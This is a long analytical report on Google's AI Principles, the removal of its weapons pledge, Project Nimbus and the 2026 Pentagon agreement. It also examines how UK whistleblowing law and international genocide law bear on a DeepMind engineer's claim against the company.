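Hassabis and Manyika gave three reasons for the rewrite. AI had grown from a niche research topic into a general-purpose technology that billions of people use. Governments and international bodies, including the G7 and the International Organization for Standardization, had published common frameworks that companies could follow. The third reason was a "global competition taking place for AI leadership". They argued that democracies should lead, and that like-minded companies and governments should build AI that, among other things, "supports national security".

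Only the last of these reasons explains why Google had to drop its exclusion of weapons. A company can sell a general-purpose technology and still refuse to build weapons with it, as Google had said since 2018 that it would. Hassabis and Manyika did not point to a common framework that deals with weapons, and the NYU Stern Center notes that the European Union's AI Act excludes military applications.

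In Amnesty International's *Google’s Shameful Decision to Reverse its Ban on AI for Weapons* (2025), the researcher Matt Mahmoudi warned that Google could now sell technology for mass surveillance, drone strikes and software that generates targets. He called on the company to restore its commitment. Several hundred employees made the same demand in a petition that the engineer took part in, as did union members at DeepMind in May 2026.

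### Whether the pledge ever covered Project Nimbus

Google signed the Nimbus contract in 2021, when the military was already a publicly named customer, and the pledge remained in place for almost four more years. Either Google breached its own principles throughout that time, or the principles did not cover this kind of contract.

One argument that Google broke the pledge relies on the word "deploy". Google promised not to design or deploy certain kinds of AI, and the weapons exclusion covers a technology's "implementation" as well as its purpose. On this reading, a product designed for harmless uses is excluded if a customer mainly uses it to injure people. The surveillance exclusion is easier to apply because it has no test of principal purpose. The argument assumes that selling access to a service counts as deploying it, which is plausible. It also assumes that the Israeli army used Google's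 service for targeting or for surveillance that broke international norms, which no published document proves.

The first exclusion offers a way around this gap because it concerns risk. Google forecast that it would see little of Israel's use, and its consultants advised it to withhold AI from the army. Both point to a material risk of harm. Google was then supposed to proceed only if it believed that the benefits substantially outweighed the risks, and only with "appropriate safety constraints". An outsider can hardly show that Google failed the first condition, because it depends on what Google believed. The case that it failed the second is stronger, because Google accepted a contract that forbids it to restrict Israel's use.

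The opposing argument is that Nimbus supplies the same services that Google sells to hospitals and banks, and that their principal purpose is not to injure anyone. Google had openly reserved the right to work with armed forces. It had also said it would consider whether it was providing general-purpose tools or developing custom ones, under the seventh of its 2018 objectives. Staff had called Maven a customised system, but most of what is known about Nimbus concerns standard products.

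This argument assumes that a technology should be judged as it is when Google sells it, whatever the customer does next. On that assumption, the pledge covers very little. It was still in force in July 2024, when Google's support staff answered the request about Gemini and aerial video. The user wanted something close to what Maven did, but under this argument the pledge did not apply because Gemini is a general-purpose model.

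Some of what staff object to falls outside the list on almost any reading. A DeepMind employee quoted in Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech* said managers had repeatedly described the military's use of their work as administrative. The employee replied that even administrative help made genocide "cheaper, faster and more efficient". Payroll or logistics software is neither a weapon nor a surveillance tool, so only the first exclusion, on overall harm, could apply.

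The list probably did not bar Google from signing Nimbus. But outside the list, under the same seventh objective, Google also promised to "work to limit potentially harmful or abusive applications" of its technology, and it is hard to see how it could do so for a customer it had agreed not to restrict.

If the pledge never covered Nimbus, its removal changed little about what Google could sell to Israel. But employees lost principles they had been able to cite when they objected to a project, as Human Rights Watch observed, even though it doubted how closely Google had followed them.

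### What a voluntary principle is worth

Google wrote the AI Principles, judged its own compliance with them and could change them without asking anyone. They were neither contract terms, which bind the parties by agreement and allow each to sue if the other breaks them, nor legal duties, which apply whether or not anyone agreed.

Israel could have sued Google for restricting its service under the Nimbus contract in order to honour the company's principles, but nobody had an obvious right to sue if Google ignored those principles to honour the contract. The former employee who complained to the SEC had to rely instead on what Google had told investors. Human Rights Watch and Amnesty both concluded from Google's removal of the pledge in February 2025 that governments need to make binding rules.

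Under English law, an employer's policy can become part of an employee's contract if the contract incorporates it and the wording is definite enough to enforce. A public statement of aims that the company has reserved the right to revise would probably fail that test, and no report suggests that the engineer relies on it. A company does not break the law merely by departing from its published principles, so proof that Google departed from its own would not establish the breach of a legal obligation that he alleges.

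The old principles may still help him as evidence. Google says it would not dismiss anyone for constructive debate in line with its policies. He can reply that he was asking Google to return to a policy it had published for nearly seven years and had called a concrete standard. That makes it harder to portray his concern as eccentric or hostile to the company. Google can answer that the policy had already changed when he objected, and that an employee who disagrees with a business decision is not free to campaign against it by any means.

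### The Pentagon agreement of April 2026

About half a year after the engineer left, an agreement with the US Defense Department showed more clearly what Google's new principles permit. Google signed it on 27 April 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). The agreement amends an existing contract and gives the Pentagon access to Google's AI models for classified work. Classified networks handle tasks such as mission planning and weapons targeting.

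The news site The Information reported the terms from an unnamed source, and Reuters could not verify them. According to the Reuters account in The Jerusalem Post, the Pentagon may use the models for "any lawful government purpose", and Google must help adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks. The two sides agree that the system "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but Google has no right to "control or veto" lawful government decisions. A Pentagon official later confirmed the "lawful use" wording to the Washington Examiner.

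In *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, Charlie Bullock, a legal researcher at the institute LawAI, told Nolan (2026) that these terms let the government do whatever it wants as long as it is lawful, and that Google would have to remove any technical safeguard that got in the way. He said OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon seemed to contain at least some guarantee against mass domestic surveillance, though OpenAI had published only part of the contract.

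More than 600 employees had tried to prevent the agreement. Their letter to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, became public on the day Google signed, and its signatories included more than 20 directors and vice presidents, according to AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026). They asked Google to refuse all classified work, warning that harmful uses otherwise "may occur without our knowledge or the power to stop them". The organisers considered promises about surveillance and weapons unenforceable because Pentagon policy bars outsiders from imposing controls on its AI systems. About a third of the signatories withheld their names for fear of retaliation, according to The Next Web's *Google signed the Pentagon’s classified AI deal*.

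The number of signatures later reached about 1,000, but Google did not give way as it had in 2018. Laura Nolan, a former employee who resigned over Maven, told Fortune that layoffs had since weakened the position of staff. She also said that Google had closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network after Maven, which made organising harder. This might help explain why the DeepMind engineer used paper flyers, although the engineer also used internal forums and email.

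Google defended the agreement in a statement quoted in Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026). A spokesperson gave logistics, cybersecurity, translation and fleet maintenance as examples of its government work, and called access to its commercial models a "responsible approach to supporting national security". The spokesperson said the company remained committed to a consensus against using AI in domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weaponry "without appropriate human oversight".

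This commitment is narrower than the one Google deleted. The 2018 exclusion of surveillance covered people in any country, while the new statement covers only domestic surveillance, which for the Pentagon means surveillance inside the United States. The 2018 exclusion of weapons applied whether or not a human gave the order to fire. The new statement allows weapons with enough human oversight, but neither it nor the reported terms define how much is enough.

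Google might have signed the same agreement under the old principles by arguing, as it could over Nimbus, that it was selling a general-purpose model. But employees could then have objected by citing the published exclusion of weapons. The current principles contain no such exclusion, and Google (2026) presents them as still guiding its work.

Google still turns down some weapons work. On 11 February 2026 it withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop voice-controlled drone swarms, although its entry had been among the successful ones. Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026) cites internal records showing that the decision followed an ethics review, though Google's official reason was a lack of resources. Google's 2018 objectives already distinguished between building a weapons system and selling a general model that an army may use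 in one. Hassabis and Manyika kept this distinction in 2025, when they wrote that Google would consider whether a project needed "bespoke" development. It would have led Google to refuse the drone contest and accept Nimbus, with or without the pledge.

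## Whistleblowing: when a complaint at work is a protected disclosure

To qualify for whistleblower protection, the engineer has to show that at least one of his flyers, posts, emails or remarks to HR was a protected disclosure, meaning information about wrongdoing, passed on in a way that gives a worker legal protection. Objecting to a lawful business decision, such as Google's rewriting of its AI Principles, is not enough. If he made a protected disclosure, the law forbade Google to treat him badly because of it. A dismissal mainly for that reason would also be automatically unfair, even if he had not worked there long enough to bring an ordinary unfair dismissal claim.

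The definition is in sections 43A to 43H of the *Employment Rights Act 1996*. A worker makes a protected disclosure only if:

1. the worker discloses information;
2. the information concerns a kind of wrongdoing on the Act's list;
3. the worker reasonably believes that the information tends to show that wrongdoing;
4. the worker reasonably believes that the disclosure is in the public interest; and
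5. the information goes to a recipient the Act permits, on the conditions it sets for that recipient.

### Information and allegation

The leading case on the first element is the Court of Appeal's *Kilraine v London Borough of Wandsworth* (2018). Karen Kilraine, who managed education projects for the council, had written a letter complaining of "numerous incidents of inappropriate behaviour towards me", including "repeated sidelining". The employment tribunal held that the letter was not a disclosure because it made allegations and therefore gave no information.

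Lord Justice Sales held that this was the wrong test, since the same sentence can be both an allegation and information. The statement must contain enough specific facts to be capable of tending to show one of the listed kinds of wrongdoing. Kilraine still lost because her letter was too vague to meet that standard.

Sales borrowed a hospital example from an earlier case. A worker who tells a manager "You are not complying with Health and Safety requirements" gives no facts, unlike one who reports that nobody has cleaned the wards for two weeks and that needles were lying around yesterday. But if the first worker takes the manager to the ward and points at the needles while speaking, the scene supplies the missing facts and the same sentence becomes a disclosure.

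This helps anyone whose message was short, but the worker has to explain the context in the claim form and in evidence, so that the employer can dispute it. Kilraine's barrister argued on appeal that her letter was part of a long series of complaints, which might contain the facts it lacked. The court refused to look for those facts because nobody had specified them.

According to a paper from the barristers' chambers 11KBW, anyone who has advised on a whistleblowing case has probably thought about this distinction.

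### The listed wrongs and the legal duty

The list in section 43B covers crimes, breaches of a legal obligation, miscarriages of justice, danger to anyone's health or safety, damage to the environment, and the deliberate concealment of any of these. Parliament added sexual harassment from 6 April 2026, according to a UK government factsheet, too late to affect this claim. The wrongdoer need not be the employer. The wrong can happen in Britain or abroad, whichever country's law applies to it, so events in Gaza can count.

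According to Foxglove, the engineer relies on a breach of a legal obligation, alleging that Google failed to prevent genocide as international law requires. To rely on this item in the list, a worker must have had a *legal* obligation in mind. The claimant in the Employment Appeal Tribunal case *Eiger Securities LLP v Korshunova* (2016) failed on this point.

Korshunova worked for a brokerage. She found her managing director trading from her computer, under her name, without telling the clients who he was. She told him that this was wrong and that her clients did not like it. The firm later took three client banks away from her and dismissed her. The employment tribunal upheld her whistleblowing claims.

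On appeal, Mrs Justice Slade agreed that Korshunova had disclosed information, because the director had not known what the clients thought. But the tribunal had found only that Korshunova believed the director was breaking "some Industry Guidance or rules". Conduct can be immoral, undesirable or contrary to guidance without being unlawful, and the tribunal had not identified the law she thought he was breaking. Slade set the decision aside and sent the case to a new tribunal.

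Slade accepted that a worker's identification of the legal obligation need not be "detailed or precise", and that in an obvious case the worker need not identify it at all. Her example of an obvious case was *Bolton School v Evans*, in which an employee broke into a school's computer system and told the headmaster what he had done, to draw attention to poor data protection. It was obvious that a leak of pupils' private information might put the school in legal trouble.

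Genocide is obviously illegal, but it is much less clear whether a company that sells cloud services has a legal duty to prevent one. In the published lines from his flyers, the engineer accuses Google of supplying the perpetrators but does not mention such a duty.

He also has to show that he was thinking of the duty at the time. In *Kilraine* the claimant also relied on an email telling an HR officer that her line manager had been unhelpful when she reported a safeguarding concern. Her witness statement named no legal duty that the council had broken. Her barrister suggested one at the hearing, but the tribunal dismissed it as "a very recent thought" and struck out that part of her claim before hearing any witnesses. The Court of Appeal held that the tribunal was entitled to do so. An email or forum post in which the engineer mentioned a duty to prevent genocide, written before Google reacted,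 could therefore help him more than any legal argument made now.

Two other items on the list might suit him better, because neither requires Google to have broken a duty of its own. A disclosure can concern a crime by anyone, including a foreign army, or a danger to the health or safety of "any individual". The published accounts mention only the legal obligation, but they are short and the claim form may well include more. If it does not, he might need the tribunal's permission to amend it.

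### Mistaken beliefs and the public interest

The engineer does not have to prove that Google broke the law. In *Babula v Waltham Forest College*, a 2007 Court of Appeal case, an American lecturer took over a business studies course. According to Thompsons Solicitors, he found the students far behind, and they blamed the previous lecturer for spending the time on religious studies. Babula reported what he believed was the crime of inciting religious hatred. No such crime existed at the time, but the court held that his disclosure could still qualify because he reasonably believed the crime existed.

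The test has two parts: the worker must actually hold the belief, and the belief must be reasonable. XpertHR's *Whistleblowing*, a summary of the case, notes that the law also protects a worker who is mistaken about a legal obligation. *Babula* is consistent with *Eiger*, because a worker can be wrong about what the law requires and still be protected, so long as the worker had some legal requirement in mind.

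The tribunal can find in the engineer's favour on this point without deciding whether Israel committed genocide, or whether a company can be liable for failing to prevent one. It has to decide what he believed and whether he had reasonable grounds for believing it, given what he knew in 2025.

He should find the public interest requirement easier to meet. Parliament added it in 2013, mainly to stop workers from using whistleblowing law to pursue complaints about their own contracts. In *Chesterton Global Ltd v Nurmohamed* (2017), an estate agent had told a director that the firm was manipulating its internal accounts by £2 million to £3 million, which reduced staff commission. He was mostly worried about his own pay, but he also told her that the manipulation affected more than 100 senior managers. The Court of Appeal upheld his claim.

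Lord Justice Underhill considered four factors useful: how many people's interests the disclosure served, how important those interests were and how badly the wrongdoing affected them, whether the wrongdoing was deliberate, and who the alleged wrongdoer was. At least three of these weigh strongly in favour of an accusation that one of the world's largest companies is helping an army to commit genocide. Deliberateness is more debatable, because a company can deliberately sell a service without intending what the customer does with it.

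Underhill also held that the public interest need not be the worker's main motive, and doubted whether it had to be a motive at all. So Google would gain little on this element by pointing out that the engineer has a personal connection with Palestinians or was also encouraging colleagues to join a union. A worker may also justify the belief with reasons that occurred to him only later. This is more generous than the approach to the legal obligation in *Kilraine*, where the worker could not rely on a later thought.

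### Telling colleagues

The claim may be weakest on who received the disclosures. Under section 43C, a worker who makes a qualifying disclosure to the employer does not have to meet any further condition. But the engineer gave his flyers to colleagues, and he seems to have sent many of his emails to them too.

The Act does not define which people inside a company count as the employer. The leading cases do not settle whether telling a colleague of equal rank would count as telling the employer, because the workers in them went to people with authority or a relevant role. Nurmohamed spoke to a director and to the head of HR, Korshunova to her managing director, and Kilraine sent her email to an HR officer.

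The wording of the Act favours Google on whether telling colleagues counts as telling the employer. A fellow engineer is not "his employer" in ordinary English, and Parliament set stricter conditions for disclosures to almost anyone other than the employer. If every colleague counted as the employer, a worker could avoid those conditions by telling the whole office.

The engineer can reply that he was also speaking to the company. He used Google's own forums, and Foxglove says he was trying to alert "colleagues and management". Nothing in the Act removes protection from a message to a manager just because other people also received it. A post or email that reached managers is therefore much more likely to qualify than a flyer he handed to someone at the next desk.

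His statements to HR are an even stronger candidate, since HR staff represent the employer. If he explained in those meetings what he thought Google was supplying and why he thought it unlawful, those statements could be a protected disclosure even if none of the flyers was. The published accounts describe the impression HR left on him, but not what he told HR.

A manager who had heard only vaguely that someone was protesting would probably not count as aware of a protected disclosure. In *Nicol v WTTC*, a 2024 appeal summarised by the law reporting body ICLR, a worker had sued his employer and a woman who had heard about his concerns from an HR consultant but had not seen his email. The tribunal found that she had not learned enough detail to be aware of a protected disclosure, and the EAT dismissed his appeal. A Google manager who knew only that an engineer was distributing flyers about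 Gaza might be in the same position.

Section 43C also covers disclosures to a person or company other than the employer, if their conduct is mainly to blame. If the engineer's employer was a British Google company and he thought the fault lay with a different Google company that had signed the Nimbus contract, he could have taken his concern to that company.

A worker can also make a disclosure through a procedure the employer has authorised. *Whistleblowing protection*, an article by Berkshire (2025) for the law firm Browne Jacobson, describes a case in which the EAT read "authorised procedure" broadly and held that a Mrs Chase's disclosure to her employer's external auditor qualified. If Google's policies invited staff to raise legal or ethical concerns on an internal forum, the engineer could argue that posting there was such a procedure, but it is hard to imagine a policy that would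 cover the flyers.

Whichever route he relies on, he should choose it early. In 2016, at an earlier stage of *Kilraine v London Borough of Wandsworth*, the EAT considered a disclosure that Kilraine had made to someone other than her employer. She had relied on the rule on authorised procedures, which did not fit the facts. Another part of section 43C might have fitted, but the EAT would not let her switch to it.

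### The stricter routes

If colleagues do not count as the employer, he would have to rely on the later sections. Sections 43D to 43F would not help him, because they cover disclosures to a lawyer while getting legal advice, to a government minister if the employer is a publicly appointed body, and to a regulator on an official list. Sections 43G and 43H can cover a disclosure to anyone, including a colleague or a journalist.

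Under both sections, the worker must not be acting for personal gain and must reasonably believe that the information, and any allegation in it, is "substantially true". This is a stricter test than reasonably believing that the information *tends to show* wrongdoing. The engineer would have to show reasonable grounds for believing that Google was providing "military AI" and that the forces receiving it were committing genocide. The first belief is easier to justify if by "military AI" he meant AI supplied to an army than if he meant AI used in combat.

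Section 43G then requires one of three things:

- The worker reasonably believed that the employer would punish a disclosure made to it or to a listed regulator.
- No listed regulator covers the matter, and the worker reasonably believed that telling the employer would probably lead to the concealment or destruction of evidence.
- The worker had already told the employer or a listed regulator substantially the same thing.

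The published accounts don't show that the engineer met any of these conditions before the HR meetings, though an earlier email to a manager might satisfy one. His position was stronger after the meetings. He may by then have told HR what he was telling his colleagues, and if HR did discourage him from raising the subject, he had some reason to fear what would happen if he raised it again. The later flyers and posters might therefore qualify under section 43G even if the earlier ones did not.

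Telling those particular people must also have been reasonable in all the circumstances. The tribunal considers who they were, how serious the wrongdoing was, whether it was continuing, what the employer did about any earlier disclosure, and whether the worker followed the employer's procedure in making that disclosure.

Google can argue that colleagues on other teams had no power over a cloud contract, and that the company had proper channels for such concerns. The engineer can point to Project Maven, which Google gave up in 2018 after staff told one another about it and protested. He can add that keeping the matter inside the company was more moderate than going to a newspaper.

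Section 43H covers failures of "an exceptionally serious nature". It does not require an earlier disclosure or a fear of punishment, although the choice of recipient must still be reasonable. A failure to prevent genocide would surely be serious enough. This looks like his best route for the first batch of flyers, provided he can also satisfy the first four elements of the definition.

### Three statements put to the test

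Two of the statements below come from the flyers. The third is an email invented for comparison, and no report suggests that he sent anything like it:

> The draft contract of 27 March 2024 shows that Israel's defence ministry wants our consultants to help more of its units use Google Cloud. I believe that by doing this work Google is breaching its duty to prevent genocide under the Genocide Convention.

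| Element | "Google provides military AI to forces committing genocide" | "Is your paycheck worth this?" | The invented email |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Doubtful alone | No | Yes |
| Listed wrongdoing | A crime, yes; a legal duty on Google, only by implication | No | Yes, a named duty |
| Reasonable belief that it tends to show the wrongdoing | Depends on what else he knew | Nothing to assess | Arguable |
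| Reasonable belief in the public interest | Very likely | Nothing to assess | Very likely |
| Recipient | Colleagues, so probably only under the stricter routes | The same | No further condition if sent to a manager |

The sentence about military AI falls between the two hospital examples. It is more specific than "Google is acting unlawfully" because it describes a supplier, a type of product and a kind of customer. But it doesn't identify the product, the contract, the date or the army. On its own, it could fail for the same reason as Kilraine's letter.

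The flyer's context might help his claim. If the flyer also carried a summary of the Nimbus documents, or plainly referred to news reports he had posted on the forum, those facts could count as part of the message. He would have to specify them in his claim and show that the people who received the flyer would have understood the reference. General awareness in the office that Google had contracts with Israel would be a weaker basis, and Google could fairly ask which facts he meant.

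The question about pay conveys no fact, so it fails at the first element, but that need not hurt his claim. In *Eiger*, Slade read Korshunova's complaint and her report of the clients' views together, because people often mix accusation with information. If both lines were on the same flyer, a tribunal would presumably take "this" to mean the supply of military AI and judge the flyer as a whole.

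The email is far stronger but could still fail. A draft contract shows what the ministry wanted to buy, but not what the units would do with the service or that it would contribute to genocide. Kilraine's email about safeguarding had the same defect. It gave real information about one unhelpful manager, but by the time of the appeal she was relying on the council's general duty to have proper arrangements in place, and one manager's conduct did not tend to show a breach of that duty. The invented email would be stronger if it added evidence of what the army was doing and what Google knew about it.

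The email also repeats information about the draft contract that TIME had published in April 2024, but that alone does not disqualify it. Under section 43L, telling people something they already know counts as a disclosure if it brings the information to their attention, as the employer's barrister accepted in *Eiger*. The section makes no exception for facts that come from a newspaper, so the engineer could have made a disclosure by sending a manager a published article and explaining which law he thought Google was breaking. The article would still need to contain facts capable of supporting that belief.

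Quoting an unpublished contract would make the email more informative but riskier. A disclosure is not protected if the worker commits a crime by making it. Under section 43G, the tribunal also considers whether the disclosure breached a duty of confidentiality that the employer owed to someone else, possibly including the Israeli government. But Google could not use a confidentiality clause in the engineer's own contract to prevent a protected disclosure, because section 43J makes such a clause void to that extent.

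### Protest, grievance and disagreement over policy

Much of what the engineer did would ordinarily be called protest. The Act does not protect protest as such, but a protest can include a protected disclosure. A worker who wants to embarrass the company, recruit colleagues to a campaign or stop a contract can still make one, because motive does not decide whether a disclosure is protected. The practical difficulty is that a good slogan leaves out the details the legal test requires.

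A personal grievance is a complaint about one's own treatment, such as unpaid commission or a hostile manager. The engineer's objection to Google's sales was not a personal grievance, even though he felt it personally. A complaint that HR had treated him unfairly would be much closer to one, and he would then need to point to some wider feature that made it a matter of public interest, as Nurmohamed did with the accounts.

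His campaign over the AI Principles looks mostly like a disagreement over policy. In *Goode v Marks and Spencer*, as the law firm Willans describes it, an employee objected to proposed changes to the retailer's discretionary redundancy terms and later leaked information to the national press. The EAT held that expressing an opinion was not a disclosure. After *Kilraine*, a tribunal should be wary of rejecting a statement merely because it contains an opinion, but an opinion with no facts behind it still fails. The petition asked Google to restore a voluntary pledge that it was free to drop, and the reports do not suggest that the petition alleged any breach of the law. Emails that only criticised Google for dropping the pledge would fail for the same reason.

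The reported conduct spans all of these categories, and a single email may have done so too. In a message that discussed the lost pledge, described specific sales to the Israeli military and recommended a union, the passage on sales could be a protected disclosure. The engineer will have to identify the passages he relies on. Kilraine came to her hearing with a 377-page witness statement and some 4,000 pages of documents, which the tribunal ordered her to cut down. By then she had narrowed her case to four alleged disclosures, and the tribunal struck out three before it heard any evidence.

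## The legal duty the engineer says Google broke

According to Foxglove, the legal obligation that the engineer accuses Google of breaking is a duty under international law to prevent genocide. Neither Foxglove nor the press has said which treaty or statute he relies on, or how he gets from international law to a technology company. To prove that Google really broke such an obligation, he would need four premises:

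1. Israel was committing genocide or war crimes in Gaza, or there was a serious risk that it would.
2. The law required Google to help prevent this, or at least not to assist it.
3. Google's services contributed to the crimes.
4. Google knew enough about the crimes and its own contribution to be at fault.

Journalists have shown that Google supplied the Israeli military but have found little about how the army used its services, so the premise about contribution is only partly supported. The premise that Google has a duty is even harder to support, because the duty to prevent genocide comes from a treaty between states. However, the engineer needs this argument only to show that he made protected disclosures, since he is not suing Google for failing to prevent genocide. He can be wrong about some of the argument and still show that.

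### Genocide, war crimes and complicity

The 1948 Genocide Convention lists five acts that count as genocide if the perpetrator intends to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group "in whole or in part". The acts are killing members of the group, causing them serious bodily or mental harm, deliberately imposing living conditions calculated to destroy the group physically, imposing measures to prevent births, and forcibly transferring children to another group.

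Most of the legal argument over Gaza is about intent. Killing civilians, even in very large numbers, is genocide only if the army means to destroy the group they belong to. States rarely announce such an aim, so the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the United Nations court that settles disputes between states, may have to infer it from a pattern of conduct, which it does only if no other inference is reasonable. Opinio Juris' *From Fact Finding to Fact Proving at the ICJ* (2026) argues that this standard of proof is designed to make findings of genocide rare.

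War crimes are serious violations of the laws of war. They include the "grave breaches" listed in the Geneva Conventions, such as wilful killing, torture, and extensive destruction of property without military necessity. A single unlawful killing can be a war crime, and unlike genocide, war crimes require no intent to destroy a group. The difference matters to the engineer because his flyer accused Israel's forces of genocide, while the belief he wants the Equality Act to protect concerns war crimes. He could have had good grounds for believing that those forces committed war crimes even if a tribunal thought the evidence of genocidal intent was weak.

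Complicity means helping another party commit a wrong, with the knowledge or intent that the relevant law requires. For states, the rule usually cited is Article 16 of the Articles on State Responsibility, written by the UN's International Law Commission. It makes a state responsible for helping another state commit a wrongful act if the assisting state knows the circumstances and the act would also be wrongful if it committed the act itself.

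A state can fail to prevent genocide by doing nothing, but complicity requires giving some help. Foxglove says the engineer raised concerns about Google's "complicity in war crimes", but it describes the legal obligation in his claim as one of prevention.

### Why the duty to prevent genocide binds states

Article I of the Convention commits the "Contracting Parties" to prevent and punish genocide. The leading interpretation is the ICJ's 2007 judgment in *Bosnia v Serbia*. The case concerned the 1995 massacre at Srebrenica, where Bosnian Serb forces murdered some 8,000 mostly Muslim men and boys. The ICJ found that Serbia had violated its duty to prevent the genocide, but did not hold Serbia responsible for committing it.

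Two English High Court judges, Males and Steyn (2025), in *Al-Haq v Secretary of State for Business and Trade*, quote the central passages. The ICJ held that:

- the duty arises as soon as a state learns, or should normally have learned, of a serious risk that genocide will be committed;
- the state must then use all means reasonably available to it, but it does not have to succeed;
- how much it must do depends on its capacity to influence those responsible, which varies with its distance from the events, its political and other links with them, and the limits that international law places on it;
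- it has no defence in showing that its efforts would have failed, because several states acting together might have succeeded; and
- it breaches the duty only if genocide actually takes place.

This reading would appeal to a critic of Google because, if the duty applied to companies, Google could not excuse itself by saying that Israel would have moved the work to Amazon. Google's agreement not to restrict Israel's use of Nimbus would also look like giving up its means of influence in advance.

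But the parties to the Convention are states, and the judgment concerns what states must do. English law adds another obstacle. Males and Steyn cite Lord Oliver, who said in a 1989 House of Lords case about the collapse of the International Tin Council that a treaty is not part of English law until Parliament legislates. The government negotiates treaties, but it cannot use them to create rights or obligations for individuals without Parliament. The same reasoning protects a company, because Parliament has made genocide a crime but has not turned the duty to prevent it into a general duty on businesses.

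Customary international law consists of rules that states follow consistently because they consider them binding, and it can sometimes enter English law without an Act of Parliament. Males and Steyn accepted that the duty to prevent genocide can be regarded as a customary rule, but found it unclear how far the rule requires one state to act against genocide by another. The material before them fell well short of the consistent practice that English courts require. If it is that unclear what the duty requires of the British government, a court is very unlikely to find that it binds a supplier of cloud services.

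On the law as it stands, then, Google probably had no duty to prevent genocide that an English court would enforce.

### Duties that could reach Google or its staff

The law does forbid individuals to take part in these crimes. *Jurisdiction to Try International Crimes* (Howarth, 2023) identifies four main statutes under which English courts can try such crimes, two of which are relevant to a supplier. Howarth, a barrister, was later part of the government's legal team in *Al-Haq*.

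Section 51 of the *International Criminal Court Act 2001* makes genocide, war crimes and crimes against humanity offences under English law. It covers acts in England and Wales, and acts abroad by British nationals, British residents and people subject to UK service jurisdiction. An Israeli officer acting in Gaza would normally not be covered. But section 52 makes it a separate offence to engage in conduct "ancillary" to such crimes when they take place outside England and Wales. Section 52 could therefore apply to someone in London who helped a foreign army commit genocide.

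The Geneva Conventions Act 1957 covers grave breaches by people of any nationality, inside or outside the United Kingdom. It expressly includes anyone who "aids, abets or procures" a grave breach by someone else.

It is less clear that Google itself could commit these offences. In English statutes, "person" includes companies unless the context indicates otherwise. However, Parliament took the definitions in the 2001 Act from the treaty that established the International Criminal Court, which tries only individuals. A prosecutor might therefore find it simpler to charge a manager than the company.

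The prosecutor would have to prove what the defendant knew, whoever the defendant was. In *Al-Haq*, a Palestinian human rights organisation argued that British factory workers who made parts for fighter jets could be liable as accessories if they knew Israel would use the parts to commit war crimes. Males and Steyn thought this seemed "far-fetched". They pointed out that even government analysts had struggled to establish what was happening in Gaza, where both sides had supplied misinformation. They said the necessary state of mind would be difficult to prove.

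Some people at Google, such as the employee who passed on the defence ministry's urgent requests for AI in late 2023, knew more about their customer than a factory worker would. But that employee could have known that an army at war wanted a product without knowing of any crime the army would commit with it. Google had also predicted that it would see little of how Israel used its software. This would help Google against an accusation that it knowingly assisted a crime, although critics can fairly say that Google chose to sell on those terms.

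No published evidence comes close to proving such an offence against anyone at Google. But English law undoubtedly imposes a duty not to assist genocide or grave breaches, and that duty applies to people who work in London. It would give the engineer a firmer legal basis than a duty to prevent genocide.

### What courts and UN bodies have found about Gaza

South Africa sued Israel at the ICJ in December 2023, alleging that its campaign in Gaza was genocide. In 2024 the ICJ issued provisional measures, binding interim orders meant to protect the rights in dispute until judgment. According to the International Bar Association's *UK court rules supply of fighter jet parts to Israel is lawful*, the court recognised in its first order that Palestinians in Gaza had a plausible right to protection from genocide. It imposed six measures, including a requirement that Israel refrain from acts prohibited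 by the Genocide Convention, but did not order Israel to suspend its campaign. The ICJ later ordered Israel to open more land crossings for aid.

The first order recognised a right that deserved protection and left open whether Israel was violating it. People often describe the order as a finding that genocide in Gaza was plausible, but British officials noted in June 2024 that the ICJ's former president, who held the post when it made the order, had rejected this reading in an interview. Al-Haq argued that the ICJ had nevertheless found a serious risk of genocide, which is enough to trigger the duty to prevent it, but the British government disputed that too.

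Israel strongly denies committing genocide. It says that its operations target Hamas and not Palestinian civilians, that it has a right to defend itself, and that its conduct complies with international law.

The ICJ's final judgment in South Africa's genocide case against Israel is years away, so the employment tribunal will almost certainly have to decide the engineer's claim without it. According to allAfrica's *Israel Has Until 2029 to Answer South Africa's Genocide Case* (2026), Israel filed its main written defence in March 2026, South Africa has until November 2027 to reply, and Israel then has until May 2029 to respond. Hürriyet Daily News' *South Africa says Israel failed to comply with ICJ orders* reports that South Africa filed a dossier on 25 August 2026 alleging that Israel had not complied with the court's interim orders. Israel says it has taken steps to let aid in.

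The ICJ has shown that its standard of proof can be met. On 19 November 2026 it held by nine votes to six that Myanmar had committed genocide against the Rohingya, a mainly Muslim minority, in 2017. This was its first such finding against a state, according to ABC News' *In a landmark judgment, top UN court says Myanmar committed genocide* (2026). Myanmar had argued that it was legitimately fighting insurgents. The judges rejected that defence and found that an intent to destroy at least part of the group was the only reasonable inference, according to Velez (2026), in *Myanmar*, a statement for the International Commission of Jurists. Israel also says it is fighting an armed group, but the ICJ will have to judge its intent on different evidence.

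The ICJ also has not yet ruled on whether a state that supported Israel shares responsibility. Nicaragua has accused Germany of "facilitating genocide" by supporting Israel. In September 2026 Germany asked the judges to dismiss the case, arguing that they lacked jurisdiction, according to AFP's *Germany urges top UN court to toss out Gaza genocide case* (2026).

Two UN reports from 2025 went further than the ICJ's orders. In September, the Commission of Inquiry on the Occupied Palestinian Territory and Israel, a panel of independent experts, concluded that Israel had committed genocide in Gaza. It found that Israel had committed four of the five acts listed in the Genocide Convention, all except the transfer of children, and inferred the intent that genocide requires. Israel rejected the report. The commission investigates for the UN Human Rights Council. Its conclusions carry weight as evidence,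 but it is not a court and cannot bind Israel, Google or an English tribunal.

The other report is closer to what the engineer said about Google. In July 2025 the UN special rapporteur on the Palestinian territories, an independent expert who also reports to the Human Rights Council, published a study of companies' role in what she called Israel's "crimes of apartheid and genocide". She named Google's parent company, Alphabet, along with Microsoft, Amazon, IBM and Palantir. According to Computer Weekly, she wrote that repression of Palestinians had become "progressively automated", listed cloud computing among the technologies responsible, and called on technology firms to stop their activities in Israel and the occupied territories immediately. She added that the companies would have withdrawn "long ago" if they had carried out proper human rights checks.

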